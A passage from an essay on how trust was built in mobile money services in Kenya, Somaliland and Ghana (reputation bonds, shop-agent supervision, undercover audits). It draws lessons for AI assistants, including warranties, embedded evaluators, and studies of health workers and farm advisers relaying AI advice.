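| $2.70 per customer, M-Pesa's profits only, 5% monthly risk of closure | $24 million | $19 million | No |

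In the last row, managers see a 5% chance each month that the business will close for some unrelated reason, such as a lost licence or a war, so the same profits are worth only about $19 million to them. Reputation is therefore weakest as a safeguard when a company is already in trouble, which is when customers most need one.

The calculation also assumes that customers are certain to find out. If they might not, the company multiplies the profit at stake by the chance of discovery. With $24 million to take and $70 million to lose, honesty is more profitable only if that chance is above about 35%. With the whole of Safaricom at stake, a chance of 3% is enough. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the bond must be larger when customers talk to one another less, when they forget, or when new, uninformed ones keep arriving. All of this applied to a service that was adding millions of customers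 a year, none of whom could see its reserves.

### Where the bond does not reach

The MTN employees who stole from the company's system did not own its future profits, so the threat of losing those profits did not deter them. A company has to control its staff in other ways, such as requiring two people to approve each entry, and customers can't easily see whether it does.

A company's promise to pay is also less credible when its customers can't easily leave. Prothom Alo attributes Nagad's growth partly to being the only mobile money service that distributed government allowances. Someone who needs the allowance will keep the account even after reading bad news about the company, so the company loses less by behaving badly.

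Zaad charged no fees. On Klein and Leffler's reasoning this ought to be alarming, because Telesom earned nothing directly from the service that it could lose. But Telesom profited indirectly. According to Stremlau and Osman, the free service kept people on its phone network, sold more airtime and saved the cost of distributing scratch cards. The phone business was therefore Telesom's bond for its promise to pay, and it may have been a strong one. Iazzolino's figures suggest that Zaad had about 400,000 active users in 2014. If 59% of them held $37 on average, ordinary accounts contained roughly $9 million, and merchants' accounts added to that. Nobody outside Telesom could compare this with its profits, because not even the government could see its balance sheet.

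Reputation acts as a bond by increasing what a company loses if it cheats, while a trust account held by a custodian reduces what the company can take. With a custodian, customers don't need to know the company's margin, its discount rate or its state of mind. The custodian also protects them as they come to trust the company and leave more money in their accounts, which increases the temptation to cheat without increasing the bond.

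### From phone calls to money

Early customers knew Safaricom as a phone company, and few can have reasoned about discounted profits. *Three Keys to M-PESA's Success* (2010) lists building trust through branding as one of the ways M-Pesa overcame its early difficulties. Morawczynski and Miscione's *Examining Trust in Mobile Banking Transactions* offers some evidence of this from interviews and observations at a busy M-Pesa shop in Kibera, a very poor district of Nairobi, between September and December 2007. Many customers distrusted the shop agents but used the service anyway because they trusted Safaricom to keep their money safe. The company had run a mobile network since 1997 and had about 70% of the market, so most of them had dealt with it for years.

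A prepaid phone customer gives Safaricom money in advance, watches the balance fall with each call, and finds out quickly if the company miscounts. Years of correct airtime balances are decent evidence that Safaricom can keep accurate records of small sums, but hardly any evidence that it holds enough cash in reserve to repay customers, because it owed airtime customers phone calls and never had to return their cash.

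Some of the trust rested on Safaricom's chief executive, Michael Joseph, who had a South African background. A customer called Andrew told the researchers that he feared for his savings at one bank because he thought its head was too close to President Mwai Kibaki, who belonged to the same ethnic group as the bank's head. He did not have this fear about Safaricom. He said everyone knew it would stay out of "tribal politics" because Joseph did not belong to any of Kenya's tribes. Other customers also respected Joseph.

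The danger Andrew had in mind was real, as the ethnic violence after the disputed election that December showed. But he was judging Safaricom by one man, Joseph, when the Kenyan state was also a large shareholder, with 35% in 2018. Joseph's origins also had no bearing on whether the money in the bank matched the total of the electronic balances. Morawczynski and Miscione call their findings preliminary and quote only Andrew at length on this point, so it is unclear how many others agreed with him.

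Trust in Telesom did not easily extend to Zaad, its mobile money service. Iazzolino found that businesspeople satisfied with Telesom's phone service were at first reluctant to move large sums by phone. Some shop owners who registered in 2009 waited about two years before using Zaad every day.

### Lending a good name to someone else

A trusted company can also vouch for another organisation. Chen, Kombo and colleagues tested this in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya* (2026). In early 2024 they surveyed 11,290 people, mostly in and around Nairobi, about My County Hub, a new website and phone menu for paying county fees and using other local services. They told a random third of respondents that the county government was introducing it, a third that Safaricom was, and a third that the two were introducing it together. Beforehand, respondents had rated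 their trust in Safaricom at 3.52 out of 4 and their trust in their county government at 3.15.

Partnering with Safaricom did not make people trust the county government more, even among the 1,330 respondents who trusted Safaricom but not the county, whom one would most expect it to sway. Trust did increase among those who already trusted both. Chen and colleagues suggest that Kenyans knew their government too well for a partner to change their minds, and that they had no way to punish Safaricom if it wrongly vouched for the government.

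Respondents who heard only about Safaricom trusted the county government less but were more willing to use the portal, and the share who asked for more information was 5 percentage points higher than among those who heard only about the county. This is the closest of the three cases to M-Pesa, because a phone company was offering a new service under its own name. The sample was unusually young and male, with over 90% of respondents under 35 and 70% male, and they answered questions about a portal rather than handing over money.

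Safaricom's name made people more willing to use a portal that the survey had only described to them. They couldn't yet know how well the portal worked, so their trust wasn't based on its reliability, and the name would presumably have had the same effect for a bad portal. A ministry that puts its own name, or a famous technology company's, on an AI assistant should expect a similar effect on use, however good or bad the assistant's answers are.

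### What an AI provider stakes on an answer

A mobile money company makes a definite promise. If a customer's balance is $40 and she can't get $40, the company has broken it. Providers of AI assistants usually promise much less. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for consumers outside Europe offered the service "as is" and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A free user could recover at most $100, and someone paying $20 a month at most $240, even if they lost a harvest because of a wrong answer. They would first have to show that the company was liable, and lawsuits against AI companies are slow and expensive.

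Such a limit is the same whether a provider's assistant is right 98% of the time or 80%, so customers can't use it to tell the two assistants apart. A warranty could help them do so. Suppose a clinic pays $1,000 a month for an assistant, a local pharmacist checks 200 of its answers, and the provider pays the clinic $50 for each wrong one. The better assistant gets 4 answers wrong, which costs its provider $200. The worse one gets 40 wrong, which costs $2,000, twice what the clinic pays. Only the first provider can afford to offer this warranty, so the offer itself is evidence that the assistant is accurate. Where courts are weak, the provider should deposit the money with a third party in advance, just as M-Pesa's shop agents paid for their float in advance.

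Insurance can pay for the damage, but it leaves the provider with less to lose from errors unless the premium rises with the error rate. To set premiums this way, an insurer has to measure each provider's errors, so its premiums would indicate how error-prone each provider is, which is otherwise hard to find out. If the insurer charges every provider the same, customers still get compensation, but they can't use the premiums to compare providers' error rates.

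The reputation bond is also weaker for AI companies than their size suggests. Klein and Leffler's argument concerns goods whose quality customers discover in use, but customers may never discover that medical or legal advice was bad. Even when they do, they expect assistants to make mistakes, so one error is unlikely to make them leave in large numbers, as a missing mobile money balance would. A provider with customers all over the world also loses little by serving Somaliland badly, whereas Telesom's whole business was there and its shareholders lived among its customers.

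A provider could quietly replace its model with a cheaper one that makes more mistakes, much as a mobile money company could issue balances with nothing behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that the switch saves the provider $2,000 a month on one client, and the client has a 20% chance of noticing. The provider would then lose money on average only if being caught cost it more than $10,000. A large hospital chain's future business is probably worth that much, but a small clinic's may not be, so the clinic would benefit if it could be sure of getting the same model as the chain.

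A brand identifies the company that would suffer from a scandal, but it doesn't give an error rate for questions about drug doses in Somali. One brand often covers several models of different quality, which the company replaces every few months. Many users don't know the brand, because they use the assistant through a clinic's app or a ministry's chat service. Klein and Leffler point out that when customers can't tell which company made a product, the damage from bad work falls on the whole industry, so each company has less reason to do good work.

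### Examiners inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

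These examiners can strengthen the reputation bond by making misconduct more likely to be discovered. In the M-Pesa calculation, honesty was more profitable than misconduct only if the chance of discovery was above 35%, and customers alone could hardly have made discovery that likely. An examiner who can read internal records and publish what they contain might be able to. The central bank relied on a technical review by the consultancy that had built M-Pesa's software. The arrangement with METR is better in this respect because METR did not build Anthropic's models.

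The comparison with bank examiners makes the AI companies look somewhat better than they should. A bank examiner has the power of the state, which can fine or close a bank, whereas the evaluators work by agreement with the company they examine. An examiner can also check whether the balance in a trust account matches the total owed to customers, but no single figure shows whether an assistant is safe or accurate.

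The examiners' reports should still be useful to someone choosing a provider, particularly if they are sometimes unfavourable and customers can read them. If customers learn only that examiners are present, that will reassure them as much about a careless company as about a careful one. METR's staff also don't check whether an assistant gives farmers outside Hargeysa the right advice about sick camels, so whoever deploys it there still has to find a vet who can check it.

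## Recruiting and supervising shop agents

In Kibera in 2007, customers who trusted Safaricom with their money often suspected its shop agents of stealing it.

### Accusations at the counter

Morawczynski and Miscione saw this at Eva's Impressions, a phone shop on the main road from Kibera into central Nairobi. It had offered M-Pesa since June 2007 and was the busiest of the Kibera shops they visited, with 50 to 65 M-Pesa transactions a day. They went there once or twice a week and spoke to users, non-users and shop agents. They had help from two Swahili-speaking research assistants, one of whom lived in Kibera and knew many of the customers.

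The shop agents complained that customers blamed them for every fault in the system. M-Pesa used the same channel as ordinary text messages, which became congested when many people were texting. A deposit could then fail, or go through without a confirmation message. One man deposited money for his relatives, waited nearly an hour for the message and left for work. He came back the next day and demanded his "stolen" money. The shop agent told him the money was in the system, but he didn't believe her, and she had to ask Safaricom to reverse the transaction.

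Another man had deposited 400 shillings and found 399 in his account a week later because Safaricom had charged him a shilling for checking his balance. The shop agent spent several minutes explaining this and showed him a leaflet of charges, but he stamped out. Other customers seem to have exploited the general suspicion. They brought a creditor to the shop, tried to withdraw money they did not have, and then accused the shop agent of lying about their balance.

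The shop agents in these stories had apparently done nothing wrong. Customers became suspicious when the network was busy, which had no bearing on whether the shop agent was honest. Their suspicion was poorly calibrated, but we can't tell whether it was too high overall, because the study doesn't report how often shop agents stole. It also covers a single shop, and several of the stories come from the shop agents themselves. Many customers had joined only in the previous few months, and none of the shop agents at Eva's lived in Kibera. In Jack and Suri's survey a year later, 65% of users said they trusted their nearest shop agent, so customers in Kibera may have been unusually suspicious.

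The distrust faded as customers dealt more with shop agents, according to fourteen months of fieldwork at one urban and one rural site (Morawczynski and Miscione, *Trustworthy Mobile Transactions*). The wider project compared Kibera with Bukura, a rural area to which Kibera's migrants sent money. *Examining the Adoption, Usage and Outcomes of Mobile Money Services* (Morawczynski, 2010) lists the project's methods as observation, individual and group interviews, and household financial diaries.

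Trust could have grown because the shop agents were honest and customers gradually found this out, or because customers became comfortable with familiar agents, whether or not those agents were cheating them. Undercover customers can help distinguish these explanations, and a researcher later sent some to shops in Ghana.

### Safaricom's rules for its shops

Safaricom recruited many of its shop agents from the shops that already sold its airtime. It had 750 M-Pesa shops at the launch and 16,900 by January 2010, too many to deal with one by one. Mas and Radcliffe describe how it divided the work. Master agents, which either owned shops or had contracts with them, supplied the shops with electronic money and passed on their commissions. Safaricom kept inspection separate from the master agents by hiring a single contractor, Top Image, to train the shops' staff and visit every shop at least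 once a month.

This was probably wise, because a master agent earned more when its shops did more business and so had a reason to overlook faults in a busy one. Top Image rated each shop on whether its branding and price poster were visible, whether it had enough cash and electronic money, and how well it kept its records. These ratings would have revealed badly run shops but were less likely to reveal ones that cheated, because few shopkeepers will overcharge a customer in front of an inspector.

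Safaricom relied on its fee system to prevent overcharging. It took every fee directly from the customer's account, and shops were not allowed to charge customers anything themselves. Fees were the same nationwide, and a poster in each shop listed them in shillings rather than as percentages. Customers who read the poster knew that deposits were free, so they could tell that a shop agent who asked for an extra 20 shillings to accept one was breaking the rules.

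Safaricom paid shop agents a commission through master agents, which usually passed on 70% of it. After tax, a shop earned 7.4 US cents on a small deposit and 11.1 cents on a small withdrawal. A shop handling 60 transactions a day, half of each kind, would earn about $5.50, almost twice a Kenyan shop clerk's daily wage. Safaricom also limited the number of new shops so that each had enough customers. A shop agent therefore had a decent income to lose if Safaricom dropped him, much as a company with a good reputation has future profits to lose if it cheats.

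Commissions paid per transaction gave shop agents little reason to handle large sums, which also drained their cash. Customers who wanted a lot of money sometimes had to withdraw it in parts over several days, and so paid more in fees.

Every shop also had to paint its front Safaricom green, which made it easy to find and showed that it was acting for the company. Shop agents had to record each deposit and withdrawal in a logbook, with the customer's name, phone number, identity number and signature. The shop, the master agent and Safaricom each kept a copy of every entry. Safaricom's computers already held all these details except the signature. Mas and Radcliffe conclude that the logbook was mainly meant to reassure people who were used to paper records, though they think the signatures also discouraged fraud.

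These measures affect trust differently. A price poster helps customers tell a shop agent who overcharges from one who doesn't. Green paint reassures customers about honest and dishonest agents alike, unless the company quickly removes it from shops that cheat. Inspections and commissions can make shops more reliable even if customers don't know about them. Mas and Radcliffe describe the system but do not measure the effect of any part of it.

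### Undercover customers in Ghana

The best evidence on what keeps shop agents honest comes from a randomised experiment in villages in eastern Ghana, reported in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2025). The companies there also set the fees, typically 1% of the amount for mid-sized transactions, and shop agents may not change them. MTN, the largest company, had about 90% of the market. The detailed figures below are from the paper's 2023 preprint (Annan, 2023).

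Annan counted the shop agents and the households near them in 130 villages, then trained local people to pose as customers and gave them cash to make real transactions. Shop agents overcharged on 22% of 663 transactions. When they did, they overcharged by an average of 3.3 cedis (about 65 US cents), or 82% of the official fee. Before the experiment, 62% of customers said they distrusted shop agents, and 59% believed they had been overcharged.

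Annan takes the gap between 59% and 22% as a sign that customers thought worse of shop agents than they deserved. The figures don't quite show this, because the 59% is a share of customers and the 22% is a share of transactions. If shop agents overcharged at random 22% of the time, 63% of customers would have paid too much at least once in four transactions. *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, gives the 59% as a share of transactions, which would mean customers did exaggerate. But the preprint describes a question about whether customers had ever been overcharged.

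The evidence that customers didn't know the prices is clearer. When Annan asked for the official fee on two sample transactions, the typical customer was right 42% of the time and the typical shop agent 80%. Shop agents had received training on the fees, while customers had learned little or nothing about them when they signed up. This also hurts honest agents. In a sample of shop agents, 81% said a good reputation was important to them, but customers who don't know the right fee can't tell which agents are charging it.

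Overcharging is also common in some other countries. Annan cites surveys by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, in which 33% of customers in Uganda (32% according to J-PAL), 42% in Nigeria and only 3% in Kenya reported it. These figures can't be compared with the 22% from Ghana's undercover transactions because they rely on customers' own reports, and customers who don't know the correct fee may not notice an overcharge.

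Still, the difference between 3% and 42% is very large, and Safaricom's way of charging could explain part of it. In Ghana, overcharging was concentrated in over-the-counter transactions, in which a customer pays cash, the money goes through somebody else's account, and the shop agent names the price. An M-Pesa customer who uses her own account sees the fee deducted from her balance, and the shop agent never handles it. But Kenya differs from Nigeria in many other ways, including how long people have used mobile money, so the surveys can't show how much Safaricom's rules contributed.

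### Official prices and a number to call

For the experiment, Annan picked one shop agent at random in each of the 130 villages, along with the nearby customers, 990 in all. Customers in one group of villages learned the official fees for common transactions, those in a second group got a free phone number for reporting overcharging, and those in a third got both. Annan's team visited three times in two months, left printed copies and asked people to repeat what they had learned. They then gave the shop agents the same information, so that the agents knew what their customers knew. The remaining 32 villages got visits but no information.

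Undercover customers returned about eight months after the last visit. In villages without information, shop agents overcharged on 29% of transactions. Information reduced this rate by 21 percentage points, or 72%. This result is the same in the preprint and the published paper.

| Information given | Villages | Change in overcharging | Change in share of customers who thought shop agents honest |
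|---|---|---|---|
| Official prices | 31 | −18.4 points | +10.7 points |
| Complaints number | 32 | −21.7 points | −4.5 points |
| Both | 35 | −21.2 points | +12.6 points |
| Any of these | 98 | −21.1 points | +7.0 points |

The three versions reduced overcharging by about the same amount, and the experiment was too small to rank them. Even the overall effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 38 points. Where customers had only a complaints number, shop agents became more honest but customers thought no better of them, presumably because customers still didn't know the right fee and couldn't notice the improvement. Where customers knew the prices, the share who thought shop agents honest rose from about 31% to over 40%.

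The preprint also compares customers' beliefs with what the undercover customers found, which comes close to testing whether trust depends on reliability. Where shop agents were not overcharging, information reduced the share of customers who suspected them by 28 percentage points, but it hardly changed that share where agents were overcharging.

In villages without information, customers were 20 percentage points less likely to suspect overcharging where it was happening than where it wasn't. In villages with information, they were about 7 points more likely to. This change of about 27 points is large, though its confidence interval runs from 6 to 48 points, and customers with information were still rather poor at spotting overcharging.

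Someone vetting an AI assistant can copy the method fairly directly by sending test questions through the same app that ordinary users have, without telling the provider which questions are tests. The remedy is harder to copy. A fee is a single number that fits on a poster, but few questions about land law or a sick child have answers that could be posted for users to check. The results for the complaints number suggest that a way to report errors may make a provider more careful, but that users who can't recognise an error will have little to report and won't notice when the assistant improves.

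### What honesty cost the shop agents

Customers used mobile money more after shop agents stopped overcharging them. The value of their weekly transactions rose by roughly 45%, and the share who saved on their phones rose from 62% to 70%. Shop agents' mobile money sales rose by 55%, and their sales of other goods rose by about as much. J-PAL puts the cost of the programme at about $4 per person.

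Shop agents had to be pushed into honesty even though it was good for business. Annan argues that each agent gained by cheating, while all of them lost from the distrust that cheating caused. They also misjudged their customers. When Annan asked 58 agents to predict the programme's effects, they predicted prices well but not how much more people would buy at lower prices. Most of the 29 managers he asked at the phone company expected no effect, which may be why the company had never tried such a programme.

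Annan calculates that the shop agents lost nothing. Without information, customers paid an average of 1.70% in fees on sales of 800 cedis, or 13.60 cedis. With it, they paid 1.10% on 1,250 cedis, or 13.75 cedis. This assumes that the shop agent keeps the whole official fee of 1%, but in a later paper Annan writes that shop agents get only 40% of it. On that split, a shop agent's earnings would have fallen from 8.80 cedis (0.4% plus 0.7% in overcharges, on 800 cedis) to 6.25 cedis (0.4% plus 0.1%, on 1,250 cedis).

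Honesty would then have cost him about 29% of his mobile money income. At the 26% profit rate that Annan later found in small village shops, he could have made up the loss by selling about 10 cedis more of groceries. A shop agent who sold nothing else couldn't do this, and overcharging decreased mainly among those who did sell other goods. This makes it doubtful that shop agents would stay honest out of self-interest if customers forgot the prices or the complaints number stopped working.

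### Shops that nobody had informed

Most of the villages also had shop agents whom Annan had not picked, and these agents improved too. Overcharging among them fell by 21 points according to the preprint and 15 according to J-PAL. Even a 15-point fall is more than half of their usual overcharging. Customers who have learned the official fee can use that knowledge in any shop, and they may tell their neighbours. A dishonest shop agent also stands out more once a nearby agent has stopped cheating. The effects were concentrated in villages with more competition, which fits this explanation.

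Because Annan informed customers and shop agents at the same time, the experiment can't show whether informing customers would have been enough if the agents hadn't known about it. It is also hard to tell whether the agents feared losing customers or feared complaints, which could lead to a warning or the loss of their licence. Results from the villages that received only prices suggest that the fear of losing customers was enough, but the confidence interval for that group runs from almost zero to 37 points.

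The undercover customers were strangers to the shop agents, who may treat their friends better. Annan argues that strangers are riskier to cheat because they might know the fees. He also found that in 70% of ordinary transactions, the agent and customer were neither relatives nor friends, so the audits probably resemble most people's experience, though they don't show how agents treat relatives and friends.

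### Adding rivals

A second experiment, *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2025), tested competition in 136 rural communities in Ghana, each with about 5,000 people and four or five shop agents. MTN had stopped taking on new shop agents, but Annan persuaded it to make an exception. Staff from MTN and a second provider, GCB, found about five suitable shops in each community. A third of the communities then got no new shop agents, a third got one and a third got three, chosen by lottery from these shops. In all, 170 shops joined.

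About seven months later, shop agents in communities without newcomers overcharged undercover customers on 37% of transactions. In communities with newcomers, the rate was 17 points lower. Annan rounds this 46% fall to 50%. Established shop agents accounted for much of the improvement. Their rate was 14 points lower than in communities without newcomers, and the newcomers' rate was 25 points lower. The share of shop agents who told customers the official fee, either in conversation or on a poster, also rose from 34% to 55%.

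The improvement among established shop agents is better evidence that competition reduced overcharging than the newcomers' honesty is. The companies had screened the newcomers for capital and literacy and had just trained them, so they were not typical shopkeepers. They were also still trying to win customers, and seven months is too short to tell whether they stayed honest afterward. Established agents had received no new training. They may have feared losing business, or copied the newcomers after seeing that a shop could charge the official fee and survive. Overcharging fell further where three shops had joined than where one had.

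The share of customers who thought their last transaction had cost too much fell from 21% to about 7%. Their trust in shop agents did not clearly rise, although 95% of customers had predicted before the experiment that it would. In communities without newcomers, 51% of customers trusted shop agents. The share was 9 points higher in communities with newcomers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

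Annan also measured trust with a game played for real money. A customer received 40 cedis and decided how much to send to an unnamed shop agent from the same village. Annan tripled the amount, and the shop agent decided how much to send back. Customers in communities without newcomers sent 25 cedis on average, and customers in communities with newcomers sent 1.5 cedis more, a difference again too small to rule out chance.

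Trust may have risen substantially, since the confidence interval for the survey question runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 20. The game also measures a different kind of trust. A customer may reasonably expect to pay the official price at the counter and still doubt that the shopkeeper will share a windfall with a stranger. People's beliefs about overcharging did follow the improvement, but their general opinion of shop agents changed more slowly, or too little for the study to detect.

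*Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that overcharging fell and satisfaction rose, but it leaves out the results on trust. A provider that judged the newcomers by a general question about trust could have concluded that they had achieved nothing, even though they had saved customers a good deal of money.

### Familiar shop agents and honest ones

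In a randomised experiment, known prices, a phone number for complaints and new rivals each made shop agents more honest. There is much weaker evidence for choosing agents because they are familiar, although many people in the industry assume that a local shopkeeper makes a good agent because neighbours already know and trust him. Fieldwork in Kenya found that customers did come to trust the shop agents they dealt with. But villagers in Ghana still paid too much on about a fifth of transactions, even though their shop agents were nearby and had two years' experience on average.

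Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff (2022), in *Mobile Money Adoption in Kenya*, examined whether familiarity with a shop agent attracts customers. They matched each of 8,001 adults in a national survey to the nearest of 65,835 shop agents in a 2015 census, and used the age of the agent's business as a stand-in for how well people knew and trusted the agent. The age of the business made no detectable difference to whether people living nearby had a mobile money account.

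Training shop agents seemed to help adults with no schooling. Those whose nearest shop agent had been trained were 8 percentage points more likely to have an account. Among everyone else, the difference was 1 point and could have been chance. A trained shop agent can presumably explain the menu to someone who would struggle with it alone. In 2015, 88% of shop agents had received some training, but for 30% this was just instruction in the shop, apparently from another shop agent.

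These are correlations, and companies may have trained more shop agents in places where people were already keen to join. The age of a business is a crude measure of trust, because a shopkeeper can be known for years without being liked. Having an account also doesn't show that the nearest shop agent is honest. The study therefore gives little reason to count on familiarity, though familiarity may still help.

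The census also shows a drawback of strict supervision. Only 59% of shop agents offered to open accounts, although they were generally allowed to. They had to make sure that each new account matched the customer's identity document, and they could lose their contract over a mistake. Johnen and colleagues suggest that many refused the work because it was too risky. Heavy penalties had probably made the agents who opened accounts more careful, but people who lived near agents who didn't had to sign up elsewhere.

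Posting prices is a gentler measure, if shop agents can be persuaded to do it. AEA RCT Registry's *Competition for Transparency* (2025) describes a trial of ways to persuade them in 175 communities in Ghana. In most of the communities, shop agents can collect an official price poster. In some of these, one shop agent is guaranteed a monthly prize of 200 cedis (about $17) for displaying it. In others, all the shop agents compete for the prize, and in a further group, customers can also win one by sending in photographs of the shops. The trial had reported no results by November 2025. Safaricom more simply required shop agents to display the poster and sent someone every month to check that it was up.

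## Putting people between users and an AI assistant

M-Pesa needed shop agents to handle cash. An AI assistant involves no cash, but some people may still need somebody else to use it for them. In Malawi about 30% of people can't read or write and smartphones are scarce, according to the chip maker NVIDIA. Many people there will get an assistant's answers from a farm adviser, a nurse or a shopkeeper, if they get them at all. These intermediaries might stop wrong answers before they do harm. But they might also pass on every answer, right or wrong, and make it more believable, because people listen to somebody they know.

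### A farm adviser with a smartphone

Opportunity International, a charity, runs a WhatsApp chatbot called Ulangizi ("adviser" in Chichewa) for farmers in Malawi. It hires and trains local people as farmer support agents and gives them smartphones. A farmer asks a question or points to a sick plant, and the agent types or speaks the question, or sends a photograph. The app replies in text or audio, in Chichewa or English. Mshale's *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) describes one agent, Patrick Napanja, who takes the phone round to the farmers in his area.

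Opportunity International's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a first test with 150 users in early 2024, and Microsoft reports that hundreds of support agents have been trained since then. A support agent can hold back an answer that looks wrong, and the farmer can ignore it. As these accounts describe the service, nobody else has to approve an answer before the farmer plants or sprays.

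The best-known user of the Ulangizi chatbot is Alex Maere, whose maize harvest fell from 850 kg to 8 kg after Cyclone Freddy in 2023. iAfrica reports that he followed its advice to plant potatoes as well and earned more than $800 the next year. One good harvest isn't enough to judge how often the advice is wrong, and no error rate seems to be public.

Outsiders have also had trouble checking FarmerChat, a similar service from the nonprofit Digital Green. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports that testers had to upload their own content or join a registered team, which restricted independent evaluation. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) calls the results of a survey of over 800 farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar promising. But farmers' opinions are weak evidence that the advice was good, because they needed it for questions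 they couldn't answer themselves.

### Clinical officers in Nairobi

Researchers have studied AI advice much more closely at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since 2024 they have had AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that patients never see.

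In the first version, the officer wrote up the case and clicked a button, which sent the notes to the model without the patient's name. The model returned several paragraphs of advice, which the officer could use or ignore. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58%). But they acted on only about 22% of the advice that would have made a risky plan safer.

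These officers' choices look worse than a coin toss, but the figures probably reflect habit more than gullibility. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that many were matters of judgement, and that in most the model had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who does nothing counts as adopting that kind of advice, whereas adopting helpful advice means changing the plan. Someone who never changed a plan would therefore score very badly on this comparison without trusting the model at all. The patient still gets the wrong treatment, though, and the officer may now feel surer of it.

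Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. It now runs automatically each time the officer finishes part of the record, and it shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to open a red alert before continuing, but they can overrule it. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, an officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She said the child would otherwise have just gone home.

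*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared a random half of the officers, who had the new version of the tool, with the other half, who didn't. The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated 5,666 of those visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it.

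The improvement came only after Penda put pressure on its staff. In the first weeks, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then told each officer their rate and how it ranked against their colleagues', and arranged coaching by respected peers. The rate fell to 20%.

This worked because the alerts were mostly sound, which Penda's staff had checked before they began pushing officers to follow them. But the ranking measures whether officers act on the tool's alerts, so if a new model gave worse alerts, it would push officers to follow those too. A clinic that copies the idea should also plant some bad alerts and reward officers for rejecting them.

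The effect may be smaller than the study reported. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that unusually high baseline error rates may have inflated the reductions. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of visits where the tool wasn't used. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error.

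A randomised trial of 9,691 patients followed from April to July 2025, this time with no added incentives to act on the alerts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Any benefit to patients was probably modest.

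A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely appropriate and only 42 as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel thought their decision was justified in 284 cases. At most 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned good alerts. The officers' main failing was therefore that they underused good advice. Patients were equally satisfied whether or not their officer had the tool, which is unsurprising since they couldn't see it.

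The trial also shows how little formal oversight such tools get. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. Ethics committees and a safety board oversaw the trial, but a clinic that bought a similar tool outside a trial would presumably have neither.

### Health workers in Kano

Penda's reviewers mostly judged what officers had written down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had doctors examine the same patients as 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care, and in understaffed public clinics they may be the only staff a patient sees.

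Each of 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined the patient afresh and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never reached anyone's prescription. Afterwards the doctor rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which. (An error in the software spoiled the blinding for the first month, so the ratings come from the later patients.)

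The health workers reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones.

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. The shares below are calculated from Abaluck and colleagues' averages.

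| Kind of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan towards the doctor's | Followed when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including what to record about the patient | 37% | 34% |

Overall the gap is under 4 percentage points, so these intermediaries filtered out very little. They did much better on advice to patients, which is close to what their training covers, and worst on laboratory tests. Their training included a general warning that the model could be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with, but this was evidently not enough.

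The health workers also affected the quality of the model's advice because they supplied its information about the patient. When the researchers replaced the workers' notes on symptoms and examinations with the doctors' notes, the model's recommendations on tests improved, though many were still poor. In one case, the model recommended confirming malaria with a test before treating it, and the worker made this advice worse by deleting the test and keeping the drugs. The patient did have malaria, so the drugs were right in this case.

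The clinic doctors may not be a perfect standard. When university physicians reviewed the written plans for 59 selected patients, they clearly preferred the revised ones, apparently because the model had urged treatment for high blood pressure. The reviewers may have known more about long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have known more about the patients. Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations. Even so, laboratory results gave little support for the revised plans. For example, the model's comments led to 27 extra anaemia tests, one of which was positive.

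### Business owners choosing for themselves

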